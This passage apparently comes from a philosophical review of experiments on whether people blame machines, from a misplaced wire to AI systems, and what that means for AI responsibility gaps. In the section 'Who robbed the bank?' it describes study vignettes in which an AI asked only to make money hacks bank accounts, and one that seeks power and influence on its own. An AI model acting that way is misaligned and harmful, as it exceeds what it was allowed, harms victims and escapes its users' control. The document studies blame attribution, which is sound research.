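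Three comparison sentences help to interpret these numbers. Participants gave an average contradiction rating of 7.29 to calling something a lake while declining to say that it consists of water. They found it nearly as contradictory to say "caused" while declining to say "responsible". They saw little contradiction in calling chocolate good value for money while declining to say that "we should buy it" (1.87), or in saying that someone caused an outcome while declining to say that he wanted it (1.84). The last rating shows that they weren't objecting to every denial that followed the word "caused".

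A defender of the usual view could reply that if participants heard "responsible" as "causally responsible", they would find it contradictory to assert one and withhold the other. Sytsma and colleagues therefore repeated the study with "to blame" in Study 2a and "at fault" in Study 2b, expressions they thought people would be unlikely to hear as merely causal.

| Expression | Participants | Has it, but not said to have caused the outcome | Caused the outcome, but not said to have it |
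|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 71 | 6.85 | 6.57 |
| To blame | 72 | 6.90 | 7.06 |
| At fault | 71 | 6.46 | 6.59 |

The results hardly changed. The two kinds of sentence did not differ significantly in any of the three studies, and sentences affirming causation but denying responsibility, blame or fault did not differ significantly from the lake sentence. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that each concept entails the other.

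But individual answers varied widely. The ratings in the right-hand column had standard deviations of nearly three points on a nine-point scale, so a fair number of participants must have seen little or no contradiction. Ratings of the lake sentence varied almost as much, which suggests that some of the variation came from the task.

"At fault" is the most useful of the three expressions for the dispute about the wire. When people say that snow is to blame for a late train, they may mean only that it caused the delay. Saying that the snow is at fault is stranger, so the Study 2b result for "at fault" is harder to explain on a purely causal reading than the result for "to blame".

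### Adding an excuse

These studies presented the sentences without any story. A reviewer for *Philosophical Studies*, where the paper appeared, objected that causing harm and being responsible for it usually go together, so participants might not have thought of a case where one occurs without the other, and might see no contradiction if they were given a suitable excuse for the harm.

Sytsma and colleagues tested this with another 100 people, giving each sentence a short background. In one story, a company bans employees from deleting files, but John never receives the email about it and deletes a file the next morning. Participants still tended to find it contradictory to say that John caused the file to be deleted but decline to call him responsible (average rating 6.18). With a different sentence of the same form and another excuse, the average fell to 4.16, significantly below the midpoint.

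The added stories also lowered the contradiction ratings of sentences that should seem contradictory on any view. In one story, Steve pushed Harry into a window, which broke. Participants no longer tended to see a contradiction in calling Steve responsible while declining to say that he caused the window to break (4.66). Even the lake sentence fell to 4.66 when Sally was looking at a pit of lava. Since the excuses did not lower the ratings of "caused but not responsible" any more than the other stories lowered the other ratings, Sytsma and colleagues think that the stories prompted people to take the words in less common senses. For instance, "lake" can mean a body of a liquid other than water.

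This explanation is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting part of the two-senses view. If a story can lead people to use "caused" without implying responsibility, then the word also has a purely descriptive sense. The two views would then differ mainly on which sense is the usual one. The follow-up can't settle that with two sentences of each kind and 50 people rating each sentence, and Sytsma and colleagues call for further testing.

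All the test sentences also concern people (John, Brian and Steve). It sounds contradictory to say that John caused a loss and then add that you are not saying he is at fault, but the same sentence about a wire may not. A speaker might well say, "The red wire caused the short circuit, but by that I am not saying that it is at fault." If participants found this as contradictory as the sentence about John, the causal reading of *Crossed Wires* would be much less plausible. If they found it sensible, Sytsma would need to explain why "cause" carries a judgment of fault for people but not for machine parts.

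### Figures of speech and careless electricians

Blaming a wire might be a manner of speaking, like saying that a car refuses to start. The difference in how people judge the two wires doesn't rule this out, because figurative blame can also depend on norms. For example, people blame the weather when it spoils a picnic, but seldom when it matches the forecast. A better test would be to ask participants whether the wire is *literally* to blame or only so to speak, and then check whether the norm effect remains among those who choose "literally".

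Even if participants blame the wire only figuratively, that alone doesn't restore Hitchcock and Knobe's premise. They would also have to show that the same participants meant "caused" literally. Someone who speaks loosely in blaming the red wire may be speaking just as loosely in calling it, and not the black wire, the cause. A loose use can also become regular enough to be an ordinary meaning, as it did with the legs of a table, so Sytsma's cautious claim about how people use the terms could still hold.

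Another possibility is that people blame the wire because they have nobody else to blame. Wires don't move by themselves, so a reader may suspect that somebody installed the red one badly. A reader who can rate only the wire may express that suspicion by blaming it. The blame could then be moral after all, but directed at a person the story never mentions.

*Causal Stories* offers a little evidence on this. When both wires moved around inside the machine by design, 72% of people said that the red wire caused the short circuit and 48% said that the black one did. This gap of 24 percentage points is smaller than the gap for the same question in the original story, as one would expect if some people had been thinking of a careless electrician. But each question had only 25 answers, too few to establish that the gap shrank, or even that it exists in the moving-wire version. The change also leaves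 the engineer as a possible culprit, because it is bad design to let a wire move near a battery that it must never touch. And these participants answered a question about cause rather than blame.

A more direct test would let participants divide the blame among the wire, the installer and the designer. If the wire's share fell to almost nothing when participants could also blame the people, those who had blamed the wire were probably blaming the people indirectly. Researchers could also describe an accident that is no one's fault, such as a small earthquake that shakes the red wire out of a sound fitting. Sytsma's reading predicts that people would still blame the wire, because it would still be where it was not supposed to be.

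*Crossed Wires* also relies on a single, unusual story. The story in effect specifies what each wire is "supposed" to do, by assigning one to the battery and keeping the other away from it. People also commonly describe electrical failures in terms of faults and faulty parts, which may make it easier to find fault with a wire than with, say, a collapsing shelf or a leaking boot.

Studies of more sophisticated machines suggest that the pattern extends beyond wires. Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame* that people blamed norm-violating machines more than norm-conforming ones in stories about driving, medicine and the military. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports very similar scores for blame and causality when automated cars crashed. But an automated car responds to its surroundings and selects a course, so people may blame it because they see it as something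 like an agent. They have much less reason to see a wire, a shelf or a boot that way.

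## What blaming artifacts means for responsibility gaps in AI

Sytsma mentions neither AI nor responsibility gaps in the abstract of *Crossed Wires*, so any lesson about them is inferred from the findings. A responsibility gap arises when someone seemingly ought to answer for a harm, but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers who worry that AI will open such gaps usually accept the agent assumption, which rules out holding the machine itself responsible. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people do blame robots and AI systems. If people also blame a misplaced wire, those findings may be weaker evidence of how people see AI than they appear.

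### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the original argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator answers for what happens while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for its flaws.
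3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, nobody had enough control to be justly responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Even a candle has a specification of sorts, since everyone knows how it should burn. If people burn down their own house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted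 this delay. Matthias regards such errors as a feature of the elevator, not a product flaw, because learning by trial and error involves them.

Unpredictable behavior may not imply a lack of control. A manufacturer who cannot foresee a particular delay can still foresee that there will be delays, and Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising the dangers. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander may have no control over the harm an autonomous weapon does but still control the risk of it.

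A harm can also have no culprit without leaving a responsibility gap. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm when it falls into a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Some philosophers would also treat harms done by learning machines as accidents. Matthias thinks there will be too many of these harms for that, and that they will threaten both ordinary morality and the legal idea of liability.

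### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that compensating victims is easier than finding someone to punish. The law can make companies pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay the victims. But when an agent causes a moral harm, people also look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and robots will cause more such harms as they take on more work. A robot lacks the mental states that make a wrongdoer culpable, such as intention or recklessness. Its makers may have neither intended nor foreseen what it did, and any blame they do bear is spread thinly over a large team. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

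Danaher fears that the retribution gap will lead people to pick scapegoats, or to lose trust in a legal system that punishes no one. The gap could also make people more willing to listen to those who oppose retribution altogether.

One objection is that people will simply punish the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his car with a branch when it breaks down. Danaher replies that people who punished robots would be tricking themselves, and that manufacturers could exploit the habit by building robots that draw blame away from the company. Danaher cites experiments in which people held a robot less responsible if it looked less human, or blamed it less if it explained what it was doing, though neither has much to do with whether it deserves blame.

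The objection and the reply both assume that people who blame a machine are treating it as something like a person. The red wire example suggests they may not be, since someone can say that the wire is to blame, in the broadly normative sense, without wanting to punish it. Surveys in which people blame robots are therefore weak evidence that the robots satisfy anyone's wish for retribution. This helps Danaher against the objection, but the surveys are equally weak evidence that people wanted retribution in the first place. Researchers could find out by asking participants who blame a robot whether anyone, or anything, still deserves punishment.

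### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. Kiener starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous to treat the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgment of his part in it. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have.

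Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol designed its software, which occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software error nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Both Carol and Dan must answer for it, and in a realistic case so must testers, regulators and consultants.

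How far this closes the gap depends on what responsibility includes. For Matthias, it can mean that a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise them. Kiener identifies many people who are responsible in the first sense, and denies that they need the control Matthias demands. But being answerable without fault does not make someone a fair target of resentment or punishment, so Danaher's gap remains.

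The wire is not responsible in either way, because it had no obligations, has no reasons to give and cannot apologize. Calling it responsible does not identify anyone who can answer to the owner of the broken machine. The same is true of an AI system if people blame it only in the way they blame a wire. A system that generates a fluent apology is harder to classify, but the apology alone would not show that it had accepted an obligation.

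### An old dispute about responsibility

Oimann and Tollon think much of this debate restates a disagreement that goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. On one view, a person's capacities, such as control and knowledge, determine whether that person is responsible, and other people's reactions are at best a good guide to whether the person has those capacities. On the other view, which Strawson inspired, being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible.

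Those who believe in the gap tend to start from capacities. Robert Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon can be independent enough to excuse its programmers and commanders but not enough like a person to take responsibility itself. Himmelreich also starts from capacities but concludes that the humans have them. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and see no gap, because practices can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from practices and accepts the gap.

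If capacities settle who is responsible, Sytsma's participants have told us only how they use a word. Surveys matter much more if practices settle it, because the participants' answers then seem to be evidence that the wire is responsible, which is an uncomfortable result. Defenders of the practice-based view already face a similar problem about young children, who would not become morally responsible just because most people began to blame them. They usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. To use that reply here, they would have to distinguish resentment, which does not fit a wire, from the milder criticism that does. They would need the same distinction before drawing any conclusion from surveys about AI.

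One could also hold that an AI system can itself be blameworthy in a limited sense. Danaher allows that blaming a robot may sometimes be right. On the broadly normative reading, a diagnostic program that misses a tumor is to blame because it failed to perform its function. This claim is easy to accept because it requires so little of the program, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the error or explain it. The program would deserve reproach only if it could understand and respond to moral reasons, and the Machine Case provides no evidence that it can.

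### A warning system that did its job

An experiment in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) seems to contradict Sytsma. Each of the 746 participants read one version of a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches with the right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The versions differed in whether the assistant was on and whether the driver crashed. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

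When there was a crash, the assistant's average rating was 47 points higher if it had been on, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher if it had been on, and the driver's was 43 points lower. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

A second study, with 194 participants, replaced the AI with a warning device that did not use AI, and included only the crash. Turning the device on had no significant effect on either rating. The average ratings for the device and the driver moved by 14 and 17 points, but in the same direction. If responsibility had shifted from one to the other, they would have moved in opposite directions. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and an AI system but not between a driver and a mechanical tool.

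People probably hold the wire responsible because, unlike the warning device, it was out of place. Longin and colleagues varied whether the device was on, how it gave its warnings and how the story ended, but they report no version in which it was faulty. They compared a working device with one that was switched off, whereas Sytsma compared a part that broke a norm with one that followed it. The working device is more like the black wire, which people are also reluctant to call the cause. The two results would conflict only if a mechanical device that gave its warning too late, or not at all, still received no blame.

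The results show that factors other than a broken norm can also raise these ratings. The AI assistant's ratings rose most when the driver avoided the crash, a case in which it can hardly have broken a norm. Participants may have thought that an AI contributes more than a simple sensor does, since they also rated its causal influence higher.

Participants also described the AI assistant as a tool, whether it was on or off. Longin and colleagues call this a strong dissonance, because people do not usually think of tools as responsible. If Sytsma is right, there need be no dissonance, because people can consistently regard something as a tool and hold it responsible.

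If the norm effect in the Machine Case extends to more capable machines, people should blame those machines more when they break a norm, as Meier and colleagues found. In their three studies, with 628 participants, a human and a machine acted independently and each contributed to a harm. But this finding does not show that people mean the same thing when they blame a machine as when they blame a human. They might resent the human and only find fault with the machine.

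### Robots and mere machines

Another explanation is that people blame AI systems because they credit them with minds. In 2021, Stuart and Kneer explored whether people ascribe guilty knowledge to an AI, which would help explain why they blame it. They told 513 participants about an agent that knowingly risks causing substantial harm, and varied whether the agent was a human, a corporation or an AI. Participants blamed the AI less than the human or the corporation for the same decision.

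Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, varied little more than whether each of 24 stories called a device a robot or a machine. In one story, a worker repairing a conveyor belt is impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod that either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving. In the first study, 145 participants blamed the robots more than the machines, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They also attributed more agency to the robots, by 0.27 points, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. A second study, with 143 participants, gave similar results and also found that people thought both robots and machines had almost no capacity for feeling.

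These effects are small, and the measures make them hard to interpret. The blame score averaged responses to the statements that the robot or machine caused the accident, was morally responsible for it and was blameworthy, so a higher score might partly reflect agreement that it caused the accident. The agency score included the statement that the robot or machine "can influence the outcome of situations", which someone could accept about a thermostat. So although perceived agency and blame rose together, participants may not have thought that the robots had minds in any demanding sense.

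The third study omitted the causal statement. Its 282 participants read about an armed military robot that fires during a raid in unclear circumstances, killing a girl. Half read that the robot had advanced sensors and abilities, and half that it had simpler ones.

| Average blame (1 to 7) | Simpler robot | Advanced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
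| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Dawtry and Callan take the higher blame for the advanced robot as evidence that people blame robots because they seem to have agency. But better abilities also bring higher standards. A robot that can recognize people is supposed to avoid shooting a girl, while a robot with only cameras and motion sensors may be unable to. People may therefore blame the advanced robot more because it falls further short of what it should have done. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell participants what each robot was designed to do and whether it failed. Average blame was below the midpoint for both robots, and participants blamed the two humans much more.

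### Who robbed the bank?

The AI systems in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) are much less like a wire. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI well above the user on both causation (80 against 42 out of 100) and blame (78 against 45).

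Later studies varied who chose the crime and who carried it out. The table shows the ratings for whichever of the two did the hacking.

| Who did the hacking | Cause | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| AI, ordered by a human to hack | 62.2 | 47.5 |
| Human, ordered by an AI to hack | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| AI, told only to make money | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| Human, told only to make money | 92.7 | 93.9 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people excuse the obedient AI because they think it has less autonomy than a human, who could have refused. But more autonomy did not always bring more blame. In another version, the AI decides for itself to seek power and influence, and hacks the accounts to get them. Its blame rating (73.2) was about the same as when a user had told it to make money.

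Norms of proper functioning offer a different explanation. An AI that hacks on command is doing what its user wants, although the result is a crime. An AI that robs a bank in response to an innocent request has failed as a tool, whether or not it also wants power. A human who robs a bank has broken the law, whether or not someone ordered it. This explanation fits the ratings fairly well, but Carro and Lagnado did not test it. People may also have judged the two more independent AIs differently, even though no difference was detected.

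Participants rated the obedient AI about 15 points higher as a cause than for blame, but there was no such drop for the obedient human. This is also a problem for Sytsma's view, because if calling something the cause already implies that it is responsible, the two ratings should be close for machines too. Sytsma could reply that some participants used "cause" in a less common, descriptive sense, since the AI plainly did carry out the transfers. That is possible, but then people seem more willing to separate cause from blame for an AI that follows orders than Sytsma's results for the wire suggest.

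### Does blaming the machine let people off?

Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests show that the system can attack banks, but the developer releases it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer skips the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, even though the AI played the leading role. Carro and Lagnado find this notable given the responsibility gap, since people evidently still hold developers causally responsible.

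"Crossed Wires" does not refute Matthias, whose argument is about whom it is just to hold responsible when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Both developers in its scenarios were careless or worse. A closer test would describe a developer who ran every reasonable check and found no problems. If participants still blamed that developer, they might be making the scapegoating mistake that Danaher fears or expressing something like Kiener's answerability without fault.

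The evidence on whether blaming a machine reduces blame for people is mixed. Longin and colleagues found that people assigned less responsibility to drivers with an active AI assistant. In Dawtry and Callan's first study, people blamed the manager in charge of safety as much for an accident with a robot as for one with a machine. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions.
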